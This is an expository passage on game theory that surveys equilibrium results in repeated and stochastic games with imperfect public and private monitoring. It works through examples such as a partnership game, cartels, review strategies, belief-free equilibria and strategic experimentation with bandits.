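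Renault and Ziliotto show that without such conditions, equilibrium payoffs need not converge as the discount factor approaches 1. They construct a symmetric game with 13 hidden states in which the players always know their current payoffs. Both players' equilibrium payoffs lie between 0.25 and 0.35 at some discount factors and between 0.65 and 0.75 at others, and both kinds of discount factor occur arbitrarily close to 1. Convergence still fails if the game's payoffs change slightly, or if the players can use public randomisation or communicate through a mediator. The game has several absorbing states, which Yamamoto's conditions exclude.

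### When players do not know how informative the signals are

If actions are hidden too, players may come to hold different beliefs about the state, because each knows only their own past actions. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, avoid this problem by looking for public strategies that form a PPE in every possible state, so that beliefs about the state don't affect incentives. They call such a strategy profile a perfect public ex post equilibrium.

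Suppose the partners know that a good signal has probability 0.9 when both work, but not whether it has probability 0.5 or 0.6 when one shirks. They can choose a punishment strong enough for 0.6, which also deters shirking if the true value is 0.5. This gives them 1.67 each, instead of the 1.75 they could get if they knew the value was 0.5. They cannot learn the true value while both work, because it affects the signals only if someone shirks.

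In general, a promise now specifies a payoff for each player in each state, and a version of the self-generation theorem holds for sets of such promises. If some action profiles reveal the state even when one player deviates, players can eventually adapt to it. Adding the usual rank and dimension conditions gives a folk theorem in which patient players can get almost the same payoffs as if they had known the state from the start.

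This solution relies on a state that never changes. Yamamoto (2017), in *We Can Cooperate Even When the Monitoring Structure Will Never Be Known*, considers firms that see a market price but not one another's outputs or the changing state of demand. They never learn how informative today's price is. In his equilibrium, they ignore their private beliefs at the start of each long block of periods and all act as if they held the same fixed belief. Patient players lose very little by doing this, because the initial belief hardly affects average payoffs over a long block. The punishments deter deviations whatever the hidden state is. A folk theorem holds if the signals can distinguish every combination of state and actions in the required statistical sense.

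### What better monitoring is worth

In a repeated game with public randomisation, a better signal in Blackwell's sense never shrinks the set of PPE payoffs. Kim and Obara (2025), in *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games*, explain why this can fail when the state changes. The proof for repeated games averages the promises that would have followed the poorer signal. In a stochastic game, this average may combine promises meant for different states and may not be available in the state that occurs. An earlier paper by Kim showed that the set can shrink at a fixed discount factor even when the signal and next state together become more informative.

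Kim and Obara prove that this problem disappears in the limit, when the payoffs available from every starting state converge to H. They also show that very patient players can benefit from signals that are better only some of the time. Let π̂ describe the better monitoring and π the poorer. The poorer is a weighted garbling of the better if, in each current state ω,

π^ω(y, ω′ | a) = Σ γ(z, ω″) φ(y, ω′ | z, ω″) π̂^ω(z, ω″ | a),

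where the sum runs over the better structure's signals z and next states ω″. The factor φ adds noise, as in Blackwell's definition. The weights γ are new. They can be zero for uninformative outcomes and large for informative ones, but neither they nor φ may depend on the players' actions.

For example, suppose the partners replace their usual signal with an audit in one period out of ten. The audit gives a good result with probability 0.99 if both work and 0.5 if one shirks, and in other periods they see nothing. Shirking now raises the chance of a bad result by only 4.9 percentage points, so a partner must lose about 20 after each bad result instead of 2.5. But when both work, a bad result occurs only once in a thousand periods, and the best symmetric payoff rises from 1.75 to 1.98. The partners need a discount factor of about 0.912 to sustain this payoff, compared with 0.588 for the best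 payoff under the usual signal. At δ = 0.9, they would do better to keep the usual signal.

The following table shows when an improvement guarantees that the PPE payoff set does not shrink. The results for the limit hold if H has full dimension and the starting state stops mattering.

| What improves | Fixed δ, repeated game | Fixed δ, stochastic game | Limit as δ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
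| The signal, after every possible change of state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The signal and next state, taken together | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same information, after reweighting outcomes | No | No | Yes |

These results concern information about actions, but better information about the state can make cooperation harder. At δ = 0.65, the partners cannot work in either state if they see whether it is a boom or a slump before they act. If they learned this only afterwards, they would always face average stakes of 2 and could work in every period, getting 3.5 each. Kim and Obara cite Kloosterman (2015), who found that a more accurate public forecast of the next state can shrink the set of equilibrium payoffs even when actions are observed.

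## Frequent moves and weak information

If partners discount at 1 percent per month and switch from monthly to daily decisions, δ rises from 0.99 to 0.9997, but they also learn less between decisions. The folk theorem does not apply here because it keeps the signal fixed as δ approaches 1.

### Bad news and good news

Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce studied this problem in 1991, and Wolitzky works through their idea in the partnership game. If a period lasts Δ months and r now denotes the monthly discount rate, then δ = e^(−rΔ).

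Suppose first that the only signal is a customer complaint. Complaints arrive at random, at rate β per month if both partners work and at a higher rate μ otherwise. The good signal is a period without complaints, so p = e^(−βΔ) and q = e^(−μΔ). Partners who always act alike can cooperate if δ(3p − 2q) ≥ 1, as shown earlier, which now becomes

e^(−rΔ) (3e^(−βΔ) − 2e^(−μΔ)) ≥ 1.

At Δ = 0 the left side is exactly 1, and its slope there is 2μ − 3β − r. Cooperation therefore survives very short periods if

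r < 2μ − 3β.

The best symmetric payoff, 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q), then approaches 2 − β/(μ − β).

Now suppose the only signal is a new order. Orders arrive at rate β if both work and at a lower rate μ otherwise, so p = 1 − e^(−βΔ) and q = 1 − e^(−μΔ). The condition becomes

e^(−rΔ) (1 − 3e^(−βΔ) + 2e^(−μΔ)) ≥ 1.

At Δ = 0 the left side is 0. If periods are short enough, the partners cannot cooperate at any discount rate.

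The table gives the best symmetric payoffs when r is 1 percent. Complaints arrive at a rate of 0.1 per month if both work and 0.5 otherwise. The two rates are reversed for orders. At the end of each period, the partners learn only whether any complaint or order came.

| Length of a period | Complaints only | Orders only |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1.75 | 0 |
| One month | 1.68 | 0 |
| Two months | 1.60 | 1.18 |
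| Six months | 1.10 | 1.90 |
| One year | 0 | 1.99 |

The difference arises because a silent day is almost no evidence of shirking, since most days are silent whatever the partners do. When the news consists of complaints, the partners can ignore silent days and punish only after the rare complaint. A complaint comes on 0.3 percent of days if both work and 1.7 percent if one shirks. Each complaint must reduce a partner's payoff by about 76 times the one-day gain from shirking while the other works, but the expected loss is only 0.25 per day.

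When the signal is an order, the partners would have to reward orders or punish days without them. They cannot reward an order when they already expect the best symmetric payoff. Punishing a day without an order requires the same penalty of 76, but 98 percent of days pass without an order even if both work, so the expected loss is about 75 per day. Longer periods help because two months without an order is much stronger evidence of shirking than one day without one.

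### Continuous noise

Sales or prices may instead fluctuate all the time. Suppose the partners observe average revenue over each period. Its mean is 1 if both work and 0 otherwise, and its random error has a standard deviation of 1/√Δ. This is equivalent to observing a Brownian motion (a continuous random path) at regular intervals.

The best symmetric scheme punishes both partners if revenue falls below a cutoff. Let z be the cutoff in standard deviations from the mean under effort, and let K be the loss from failing the test, in units of today's payoff. If φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, then for short periods the partners need approximately

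√Δ φ(z) K ≥ 1 and Φ(z) K ≤ 2.

The first condition deters shirking, which makes failure more likely by about √Δ φ(z). The second keeps the expected loss from exceeding the payoff of 2 from joint effort. Dividing one by the other gives

φ(z)/Φ(z) ≥ 1/(2√Δ).

For a cutoff far below the mean, the ratio on the left is roughly the distance |z|, so as Δ falls, the cutoff must move away from the mean in proportion to 1/√Δ. The chance that one partner's effort decides the result then shrinks exponentially in 1/Δ, and the loss K would have to grow just as fast. But K cannot exceed about 2/(rΔ), the value of all future cooperation.

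With weekly periods, the partners can cooperate at discount rates up to about 50 percent per month. With daily periods the limit is about 6 percent, and with eight-hour periods it is 0.03 percent. Partners who discount at 1 percent per month can therefore cooperate if they decide once a day, but not if they decide three times a day.

In 2007, Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz applied this reasoning to a cartel. Two firms choose outputs every Δ units of time and observe a price that depends on total output and normally distributed noise with variance σ²/Δ. As Δ shrinks, the best symmetric equilibrium gives them no more than Cournot profits. Treating the firms unequally within a PPE does not help either, because the price does not show which firm overproduced. According to Wolitzky, David Rahman found in 2014 that collusion is possible in more general sequential equilibria, so the collapse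 of collusion depends partly on the restriction to public strategies.

### The edge of the payoff set in continuous time

Continuous noise is less damaging if the players can tell deviations apart and shift payoff from one player to the other. Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 8*) describes a model by Sannikov (2007) in which players' actions determine the drift of a publicly observed Brownian motion. In this model, the boundary of the PPE payoff set solves an ordinary differential equation.

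The reason is closely related to the earlier argument about smooth sets. With a fixed signal, patient players need sideways shifts of order 1 − δ and have room for shifts of order √(1 − δ). When periods shrink, the signal weakens too, so the shifts they need are also of order √(1 − δ), and whether these fit depends on how sharply the set's edge curves.

Take a payoff vector w on the edge for two players, and let n be the outward direction of length 1 at right angles to the edge. If the players choose a, promise-keeping moves their continuation payoffs inward at rate r n · (u(a) − w). Incentives require random movement along the edge, with some variance σ² per unit of time. If the edge has curvature κ, this movement would carry the payoffs outside at an average rate of κσ²/2. The two effects balance when

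κ = 2r n · (u(a) − w)/σ².

At each point on the curved part of the edge, the players use the action profile that maximizes the right side. Since curvature involves the second derivative of the edge, the equation is a differential equation for the edge's shape. The necessary σ is proportional to r, so κ is proportional to 1/r at a given point. More patient players can sustain a sharper curve, and the set extends further into the corners of the feasible region.

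### A bound on incentives

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, measured how much patience and information cooperation requires in general. For any Nash equilibrium, any player and any rule for deviating, they proved that

gain from deviating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs].

All three quantities are averages over the whole game, with each action profile weighted by the discounted share of time the players use it.

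- The gain is the average increase in the player's one-period payoff from following the deviation rule.
- Detectability measures how much the deviation changes the signal. For a profile a and a deviation to a′, it is the chi-squared distance Σ [π(y | a) − π(y | a′)]²/π(y | a), summed over signals.
- The last term is the variance of the player's own one-period payoff as play moves between action profiles. If this payoff never varied, the player could not be rewarded or punished.

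In the partnership with p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the detectability of shirking when both partners should work is 0.4²/0.9 + 0.4²/0.1 ≈ 1.78. With complaints, detectability is about 1.03 for monthly periods and 0.053 for daily ones.

The proof starts from a single period. If deviating does not pay, it must lower the expected continuation payoff by at least (1 − δ)/δ times the gain. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the loss cannot exceed the square root of detectability times the variance of the continuation payoff. That variance must therefore be at least

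[(1 − δ)/δ]² × gain²/detectability.

Each period adds new variance of this kind. The variance of promised payoffs cannot keep growing, because payoffs are bounded, so it must eventually appear as variation in the payoffs players receive. Adding up these requirements over time, with discounting, gives a lower bound on the variance of one-period payoffs. Jensen's inequality turns this sum into a statement about average play, and rearranging gives the result.

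The argument doesn't use the recursive structure of PPE. It also holds when signals are private, and even when a mediator collects all the signals and privately tells the players what to do.

Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the bound to a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 1 each. A separate signal matches each player's action with probability π. The players' average payoff cannot exceed the larger of 1/2 and

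1 − (1/5) × [(1 − δ)/δ] × π(1 − π)/(2π − 1)².

At δ = 0.9 and π = 0.6, the limit is 0.87. If π is only 0.51, the discount factor must be about 0.999 for the limit to reach a similar level.

The ratio of detectability to 1 − δ therefore determines what players can achieve in equilibrium. If the ratio is small enough for every deviation, equilibrium play is close to a correlated equilibrium of the stage game, and nobody can gain much by deviating in a single period. The positive result assumes public signals that are independent across players. If the ratio is large enough for every deviation and no signal is too rare compared with 1 − δ, the players can reach every payoff in a target set except those very close to its edge. The target set contains the feasible payoffs that are at least as good for everyone as some mixture of stage-game equilibria, and it must have full dimension. The result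 excludes very rare signals because they may require rewards too large to fit inside the payoff set.

Shortening the period reduces detectability and 1 − δ in the same proportion, so their ratio approaches a constant. This makes frequent moves a borderline case, where details such as whether signals are good or bad news matter. The two results also leave a wide gap between the necessary and sufficient ratios. In a frequent-move version of the prisoner's dilemma above, a payoff of 0.9 each requires a ratio of at least 2, but the results guarantee it only when the ratio is at least about 339.

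### Large groups

A signal can also be weak because many people influence it. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) study groups in which each member's action produces an individual result with some independent error, and the public signal depends only on these results.

The errors are essential because they give somebody in a large group a bad result almost every time, even when nobody shirks, so one member's effort hardly affects whether the alarm sounds. Without errors, an alarm that sounds whenever anyone shirks could deter shirking in a group of any size.

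The measure of information is channel capacity, C, which is the most that the signal can reduce uncertainty about the individual results. With N members, cooperation is impossible if (1 − δ)N/C is large. A yes-or-no signal has a capacity of at most log 2, whatever its design, so 1/(1 − δ) must grow at least in proportion to N for cooperation to remain possible. If members receive individual ratings, as on many online platforms, capacity grows with the group, and a large group does not in itself prevent cooperation.

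This result is nearly the best possible. If the group audits each member with a fixed probability and publishes the results, a folk theorem holds when (1 − δ)N log N/C is close enough to 0. This condition differs from the first only by the factor log N.

Collective punishment requires far more patience. Suppose each member of a group has a bad result with probability 0.1 after working and 0.5 after shirking. As in the partnership, everyone gets 2 if all work, shirking gains 1, and everyone gets 0 once cooperation ends. If the group sees all the results but must punish everyone or no one, it does best to punish when the number of bad results is unusually high. Cooperation then requires a discount factor δ of about 0.99996 with 100 members, and 1 − δ must be below 10⁻²⁰ with 1,000. This is because, as with Brownian noise, only an extremely unlikely total is good enough evidence, and the punishment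 must then be enormous. Fines on individual members with bad results need not rise with the size of the group.

Sugaya and Wolitzky cite the federation of maple syrup producers in Quebec, which has more than 7,000 members. The federation monitors individual sales and can fine offenders or seize their syrup, and fear of a price war does not seem to be why its members comply.

### Judging many periods at once

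In 1985 Roy Radner analysed review strategies, in which players pool evidence from many periods before they reward or punish, much like the mediator described earlier.

Suppose very patient partners with p = 0.9 and q = 0.5 learn their results only every 100 periods and are punished if 17 or more signals are bad. If both work, they are punished 2 percent of the time. Shirking once raises that probability by about 0.7 percentage points, so each partner's loss from punishment must be about 139 times the one-period gain from shirking. Ignoring discounting within the 100 periods, the expected loss is 0.03 per period, compared with 0.25 when they respond to every signal, so the payoff rises from 1.75 to about 1.97.

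The delay in learning the results is essential. If the partners saw each signal immediately, a partner would stop working whenever the verdict was almost certain, and the symmetric limit of 1.75 would apply again.

Reviews also help explain the square root in Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound. A review can last about 1/(1 − δ) periods before discounting makes its result unimportant to someone acting at the start. The random variation in the count grows with the square root of the review's length, so the chance that one action decides the result is of order √(1 − δ). The reward at stake is worth about 1/(1 − δ) periods of payoff. Multiplying this reward by the chance of affecting it gives an incentive of order 1/√(1 − δ). If 1 − δ falls by a factor of 100, incentives can become only about ten times stronger.

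In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) replace the simple count with formal statistical tests. Players in their model agree on the probabilities with which each will choose actions, but observe only the actions themselves. They test whether each player's record is consistent with the agreed probabilities, and switch permanently to a stage-game equilibrium if a test fails.

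One version tests after every period. For each player, it multiplies together the ratios

estimated probability of the action taken/agreed probability of that action,

where each estimate uses only earlier actions. If the player complies, the product has an expected value of at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches N/γ is then at most γ/N, so the chance of ever punishing N honest players is at most γ. For example, suppose two players should each choose between two actions with equal probability, and γ is 5 percent. If one player chooses the first action 60 percent of the time, the test typically needs about 300 periods to detect it. The players must be patient enough for a punishment that far away to matter.

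This version gives only an approximate Nash equilibrium, and only against stationary deviations, where a player uses the same wrong probabilities every period. A player who complied for a long time could build up a good record and then deviate without being caught quickly.

The other version divides time into blocks and compares the frequencies in each block with the agreed ones. Earlier behaviour then cannot mask later deviations, and the result covers deviations of every kind. Capitaine and colleagues accept a weaker form of subgame perfection, in which no player at any date can gain more than a small amount by deviating, except after histories that together have a small probability. But every block adds a new risk of a false alarm, so with a fixed test, honest players will almost certainly trigger the permanent punishment eventually.

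Self-generation can already produce exact equilibria when actions are visible. The tests have these weaker guarantees, but they give the players an explicit rule for when to punish.

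## Private information and the loss of recursive structure

The recursive method works because players in a PPE always agree on which continuation payoffs come next. They may no longer agree when they act on private information, such as a private signal or their own past actions.

### Where the recursion fails

The operator B assigns one continuation payoff w(y) to each signal y, so a deviation changes the probability of each signal but not the payoff that follows it. If the other players' behaviour also depends on their own past actions, a deviation can change the continuation payoff after a given signal.

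Mailath, Matthews and Sekiguchi (2001) show this in *Private Strategies in Finitely Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* with a two-player game played twice. Each player's total payoff is the sum of their payoffs from the two periods.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 6, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 5, 6 | 1, 5 | 11, 0 | 11, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |

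The stage game has only one equilibrium, in which player 1 mixes equally between Up and Middle, player 2 mixes equally between a and b, and each gets 3. The only PPE repeats this equilibrium, so each player gets 6 in total.

Between the periods, both players see a colour, red or blue. The two colours are equally likely unless player 1 chooses Middle, in which case c always produces red and d always produces blue. Suppose player 1 starts with Down and player 2 secretly tosses a coin to choose between c and d. Both get 10. In the second period, player 2 plays b if c was followed by red or d by blue, and plays a otherwise.

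If player 1 complied, the colour is independent of the coin toss. Player 1 then considers a and b equally likely and is willing to mix as in the stage-game equilibrium. If player 1 chose Middle to gain 1, the colour always matches player 2's action, so player 2 is certain to play b. This punishes player 1, who can then get at most 1 in the second period instead of 3, even though player 2 does not know that the deviation happened. Player 1 therefore does not gain overall by deviating.

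Each player gets 13 in total. After the deviation, the players choose Middle and b. This is not an equilibrium of the remaining game, because player 2 would prefer a if she knew what player 1 was doing. A search through equilibrium continuation payoffs would therefore miss this punishment.

The players also do better here than in any subgame perfect equilibrium with observed actions, so a less informative signal can help once strategies are private. Almost any small change to both the payoffs and the signal probabilities destroys this equilibrium, but another example by Mailath and colleagues survives small changes to the signal probabilities. In that example, players use their past random choices to coordinate better in the second period.

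### Testing a partner in secret

Kandori and Obara found an equilibrium of this kind for repeated prisoner's dilemmas with public signals. Each player uses a two-state strategy that is optimal whatever state the other player is in. Such a strategy exists for the partnership when the probabilities p, q and r of a good signal are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1.

When both partners work, the signal is a poor test of effort, because shirking by one partner raises the chance of a bad signal only from 10 to 20 percent. But if one partner is shirking, shirking by the other raises it from 20 to 90 percent, so partners can learn more about each other by shirking occasionally. The best symmetric payoff in pure strategies is 1, and Cavounidis and colleagues calculate that very patient partners who randomise in a PPE can raise it only to about 1.04. In a PPE, partners must respond to a bad signal in the same way whether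 or not they were shirking when it came.

Private strategies remove this restriction. At δ = 0.9, the partners can behave as follows:

- A trusting partner works 86 percent of the time and shirks 14 percent of the time as a test. A bad signal during a test makes this partner distrustful. Signals in other periods have no effect.
- A distrustful partner shirks, and after each good signal becomes trusting again with probability 14 percent.

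Shirking always gains 1 today, but it raises the probability that a test fails or that a distrustful partner sees a bad signal by 70 percentage points. With these probabilities, the gain equals the expected loss in both of the other partner's states, so working and shirking are always equally good. Each partner gets 1.30. More patient partners need fewer tests, and their payoff approaches 2 − 0.2/0.7 ≈ 1.71, far above what any PPE can give both of them.

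The scheme works only if the signal becomes more informative when a partner shirks. With q = 0.5 and r = 0.3, it becomes less informative, so these tests would be useless. Kandori and Obara report that private strategies can often improve efficiency drastically, including in games with enough signals for the folk theorem to hold. In *Private Strategy and Efficiency*, Obara (2000) had found a symmetric equilibrium that beats the best symmetric PPE in a partnership with two signals.

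### Why independent signals go unused

With private signals, the recursive structure can be lost even if nobody randomises. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, explains this with another two-period game. In the first period, the partners decide whether to work, with the usual payoffs. In the second, each chooses G or B. They get 3 each if both choose G, 1 each if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. The second period represents the rest of a long relationship, which can go well or badly.

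If the partners observed each other's actions, they could both work and then play G, threatening to play B if either shirked. A partner who shirked would gain 1 at first and then lose 2. Suppose instead that each partner sees only a private signal of the other's action, which is wrong 1 percent of the time, independently of the other partner's signal. Each plans to work, then play G after a good signal and B after a bad one.

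A partner who sees a bad signal is sure it is wrong, because in equilibrium the other partner worked. The other has probably seen a good signal and will play G with probability 0.99. The expected payoff is then 2.97 from playing G and 0.01 from B. So the partner ignores the bad signal, and since both would do so, nothing deters shirking.

By the same reasoning, players do not work in any strict equilibrium, meaning one in which each player strictly prefers the prescribed action. This holds for any nonzero chance of error, because even a very unlikely error is a better explanation than a deviation to which the players assign zero probability.

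Hitoshi Matsushima proved a general version in 1991. Suppose that the stage game has a unique equilibrium in pure strategies, that signals are independent given the actions, and that every signal is always possible. Suppose also that players use pure strategies and behave the same way after any two private histories that give them the same beliefs about the others' histories. Then the only equilibrium is to repeat the stage-game equilibrium forever.

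### Mixing to make signals informative

Players can avoid this result by randomising, because a bad signal is then evidence about what the partner did. Suppose that in the first period of the two-period game, each partner works with probability 0.97. In the second period, a partner plays G if they worked and saw a good signal, and B otherwise. To soften the punishment, a public draw before the second period determines, with probability 0.47, that both partners play G regardless.

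A partner who worked and saw a bad signal now thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the other shirked and will play B, which is just enough to make playing B worthwhile. The punishment leaves each partner indifferent between working and shirking in the first period, as the randomisation requires. Each expects a total payoff of about 4.85, compared with 5 if both always worked and played G.

Tadashi Sekiguchi used this idea in 1997 to construct a nearly efficient equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mailath and Morris explain that grim trigger is not an equilibrium with nearly perfect, independent private signals. Players can instead each randomise at the start between grim trigger and always shirking, as long as the discount factor δ is not too close to 1. If they are more patient, they can treat the relationship as M separate games and play each one only every M periods, which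 lowers the effective discount factor to δᴹ.

In the equilibria that Bhaskar and Obara construct in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, each player's future behaviour depends only on beliefs about the other. They prove that players can get close to the efficient payoff in any prisoner's dilemma if monitoring is accurate enough. The signals therefore have to approach perfect monitoring, whereas a folk theorem keeps them fixed, a distinction that *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* draws for its own efficiency result. Wolitzky describes such constructions as delicate and difficult to generalise, because one must track what each player believes after every private history.

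### Making beliefs irrelevant

A belief-free equilibrium avoids this task, because each player's strategy is a best reply whatever the other player has seen. The secret tests above have this property, and the same construction works with private signals.

Let each partner's signal of the other's action be wrong 10 percent of the time. A partner in the Good state works, and after a bad signal moves to the Bad state with probability s. A partner in the Bad state shirks, and after a good signal returns to the Good state with the same probability. Let V_G and V_B be one partner's payoff when the other is in the Good or Bad state, and let D = V_G − V_B. If the other is in the Good state, working and shirking must be equally good:

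V_G = 2(1 − δ) + δ(V_G − 0.1sD) = 3(1 − δ) + δ(V_G − 0.9sD).

The same must hold if the other is in the Bad state:

V_B = −(1 − δ) + δ(V_B + 0.9sD) = δ(V_B + 0.1sD).

The solution is V_G = 1.875 and V_B = 0.125, with s ≈ 0.079 at δ = 0.9. Each partner's state determines the other's payoff, so the partners can reach any pair of payoffs between these two values by randomising over their initial states. Beliefs no longer matter, and one can again build equilibria from sets of continuation payoffs.

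In a belief-free equilibrium, players must respond to signals although they have no reason to. In the Good state, for example, a partner sometimes shirks after a bad signal, although working would be just as good. Wolitzky asks why irrelevant information about the past, rather than small random changes in tastes, should decide between two equally good actions. *(Ab)using Indifference* proves that if preferences vary privately in this way even slightly, the only belief-free equilibria consist of stage-game equilibria. Players with slightly different preferences cannot all be indifferent under the same scheme of rewards. Similar behaviour may survive if it involves private randomisation, but players would then care about one another's beliefs.

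Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, raises an evolutionary objection. Suppose a population uses the two-state strategy, and a few newcomers always shirk. The newcomers do as well as everyone else against the two-state strategy, because shirking is always a best reply to it. They do better than the two-state players against other newcomers, because they never work for a partner who shirks. Always shirking can therefore take over. Heller proves that every belief-free equilibrium with any cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be displaced in this way.

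### Reporting signals to one another

If players can talk, they can announce their private signals after each period. These announcements form a public history, which allows an analysis much like that of PPE. But players need an incentive to report truthfully. If a player gained what a partner lost after a bad report, the player would always report bad news. A player's future payoff must therefore not depend on their own report.

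When there are three or more players, the fine can go to someone other than the accuser, but with only two, the accused partner's loss cannot benefit anyone. If a report is bad with probability 0.1 after work and 0.5 after shirking, each partner again loses 0.25 per period on average and gets 1.75. Partners can reduce this loss by reporting only after many periods, which pools the evidence as in a review strategy.

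Olivier Compte and, separately, Michihiro Kandori and Matsushima proved folk theorems with communication in 1998. *Folk Theorem with Communication* (Obara 2005) extended Compte's technique to correlated signals. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya 2012) requires only individual full rank for a folk theorem based on the threat of returning to a stage-game equilibrium. Heller points out that these equilibria with communication are more stable than belief-free ones. Whether independent private signals can support stable cooperation without communication is an open question. If they cannot, firms with such signals would need to communicate to collude, which would matter for antitrust law.

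In *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025), players observe only their neighbours' actions and can send messages only to neighbours. The folk theorem holds if and only if the network stays connected when any one player is removed. In a chain of three, the middle player could distort or withhold all news passing between the other two. In a circle, news of a deviation can travel both ways, and players attach random codes to their messages to help expose lies.

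The condition for a folk theorem changes when players see only their own payoffs. *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Laclau, 2012) studies this case, with players who interact with their neighbours and can communicate with everyone. A folk theorem then holds exactly when no two players have the same set of neighbours. A circle of five players satisfies both this condition and Benso's, but a circle of four satisfies only Benso's, because players on opposite sides have the same neighbours.

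### When signals are almost public

Suppose each player receives a private copy of the public signal, and the copies almost always agree. A PPE can then remain an equilibrium if its incentives are strict and each player stays nearly certain that the others are in the same phase of the strategy. Mailath and Morris show that this holds for strategies with bounded recall, which depend only on a fixed number of recent signals. The earlier rule of working after a good signal and shirking after a bad one is an example, and its incentives are strict when δ = 0.9, p = 0.9, q = 0.5 and r = 0.3.

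Grim trigger can fail under the same conditions. Suppose one partner sees a bad signal and starts to shirk, but there is a 1 percent chance that the other saw a good signal and is still working. The first partner then sees ten good signals in a row. Each is 5/3 times as likely if the other is working, so it is now more likely than not that the other never saw the bad signal. The first partner would do better to start working again, contrary to grim trigger. If the copies agree even more often, this takes a longer run of good signals, but such a run is always possible.

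Mailath and Morris find that when private signals are rich enough, players can coordinate future play essentially only through strategies with bounded recall. They do not know how much this restricts payoffs in general, but in some prisoner's dilemmas it greatly reduces the payoffs that symmetric strategies can achieve.

Sugaya and Takahashi (*Coordination failure in repeated games with private monitoring*, 2013) show that no PPE survives a more general class of small perturbations if its continuation play amounts to a regular coordination game with two players and two actions. According to Heller, their work shows that generically only belief-free equilibria are robust to small changes in monitoring. Heller finds those equilibria unstable when opponents' behaviour changes slightly, so permanent defection is the only outcome of the prisoner's dilemma that is robust to both kinds of change.

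### A general folk theorem

Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved that the folk theorem holds for almost all two-player games with private monitoring if each player has enough possible signals. The result does not require communication or public randomization, and the signals need not be nearly perfect or nearly public. Private information therefore does not generally prevent two very patient players from reaching nearly efficient payoffs.

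The theorem describes what sufficiently patient players can achieve, but it gives no operator whose largest fixed point is the set of all equilibrium payoffs at a given δ, so it does not restore the method of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti. Wolitzky includes the proof among belief-free and related methods, so the doubts about strategies that rely on indifference remain relevant. In 2014, Katsuhiko Aiba published a folk theorem for stochastic games with private but almost perfect monitoring.

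### Strategies that work at every high discount factor

Indifference is also hard to maintain when players do not know exactly how patient they are. In the belief-free equilibrium above, the probability s of changing state is 7.9 percent at δ = 0.9 but 0.72 percent at δ = 0.99. If the partners choose s for the wrong discount factor, they are no longer indifferent.

The Blackwell equilibria of Cavounidis and colleagues rule out such fine-tuning because they must remain equilibria at every sufficiently high discount factor. If a player is indifferent between two actions over a range of discount factors, the two actions must give the same expected payoff in every period, including today. In the partnership, shirking always gives a partner 1 more today, so the partners can never randomise.

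This requirement matters more as information gets worse:

- If players observe one another's actions, a folk theorem still holds, but the worst punishment may be milder, because some punishments require randomising.
- With noisy public signals and no public draw, players in almost all games can randomise only by playing a stage-game equilibrium. In the partnership with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, this rules out both the small gain from 1 to 1.04 and the larger gain from secret tests.
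- With independent private signals that are all always possible, the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome of the prisoner's dilemma is permanent defection.

The last result covers games in which players are never indifferent within a single period, except trivially. It does not extend to hawk-dove, where two doves get 4 each, two hawks get 0 each, and a hawk who meets a dove gets 5 while the dove gets 1. In the one-period version of this game, each player is indifferent if the other plays hawk half the time.

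Cavounidis and colleagues have both players play dove in odd periods. Each then gets a private signal of the other's action, which is correct with probability 0.9. In even periods, a player who saw "hawk" plays hawk, and a player who saw "dove" plays hawk with probability 4/9. If both played dove in the odd period, each faces a hawk with probability 1/2 in the even period. Each is then indifferent between hawk and dove at any discount factor δ, so both are willing to follow their signals. A player who deviates to hawk in an odd period gains 1 but faces a hawk in the next period with probability 17/18, which lowers the expected payoff in that period from 2.5 to about 1.17. This loss deters the deviation whenever δ is at least 0.75.

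## Shared experimentation when play depends only on beliefs

In most of the games so far, players know what their actions are worth but cannot see exactly what the others did. In strategic experimentation, players usually see everything the others do, but nobody knows how good one of the options is, and they learn about it from one another's trials.

### A safe option and a risky one

In the standard model, the two-armed bandit, each player continually divides effort between a safe arm with a known return and a risky arm of unknown quality. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) consider N players whose risky arms are either all good or all bad. One example is oil companies that can stay at an established site or explore a new one.

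Suppose a company earns s = 1 a year at the old site. If the new site is good, a company that explores it full-time makes a discovery once every ten years on average. Each discovery is worth 20, so the company earns g = 2 a year on average. If the new site is barren, it yields nothing, so the first discovery by any company proves that the site is good, and all the companies move there permanently.

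A company that explores gives up income from the old site, but all the companies learn equally from its results. Information is therefore a public good, as Bolton and Harris pointed out in *Strategic Experimentation* (1999), and each company would rather let the others explore.

### The belief as the state

Let p now be the probability that the companies assign to the new site being good. They start with the same p and see the same evidence, so they always agree. Let λ be the rate at which one full-time explorer makes discoveries at a good site, here 0.1 a year, and let K be the number of full-time explorers, with part-time effort counted as a fraction. While nobody finds anything, Bayes' rule gives

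dp/dt = −Kλp(1 − p).

Each company-year of failure multiplies the odds that the site is barren by e^0.1, or about 1.105. If p starts at 1/2, ten company-years without a discovery reduce it to 0.27. A discovery raises it to 1 at once.

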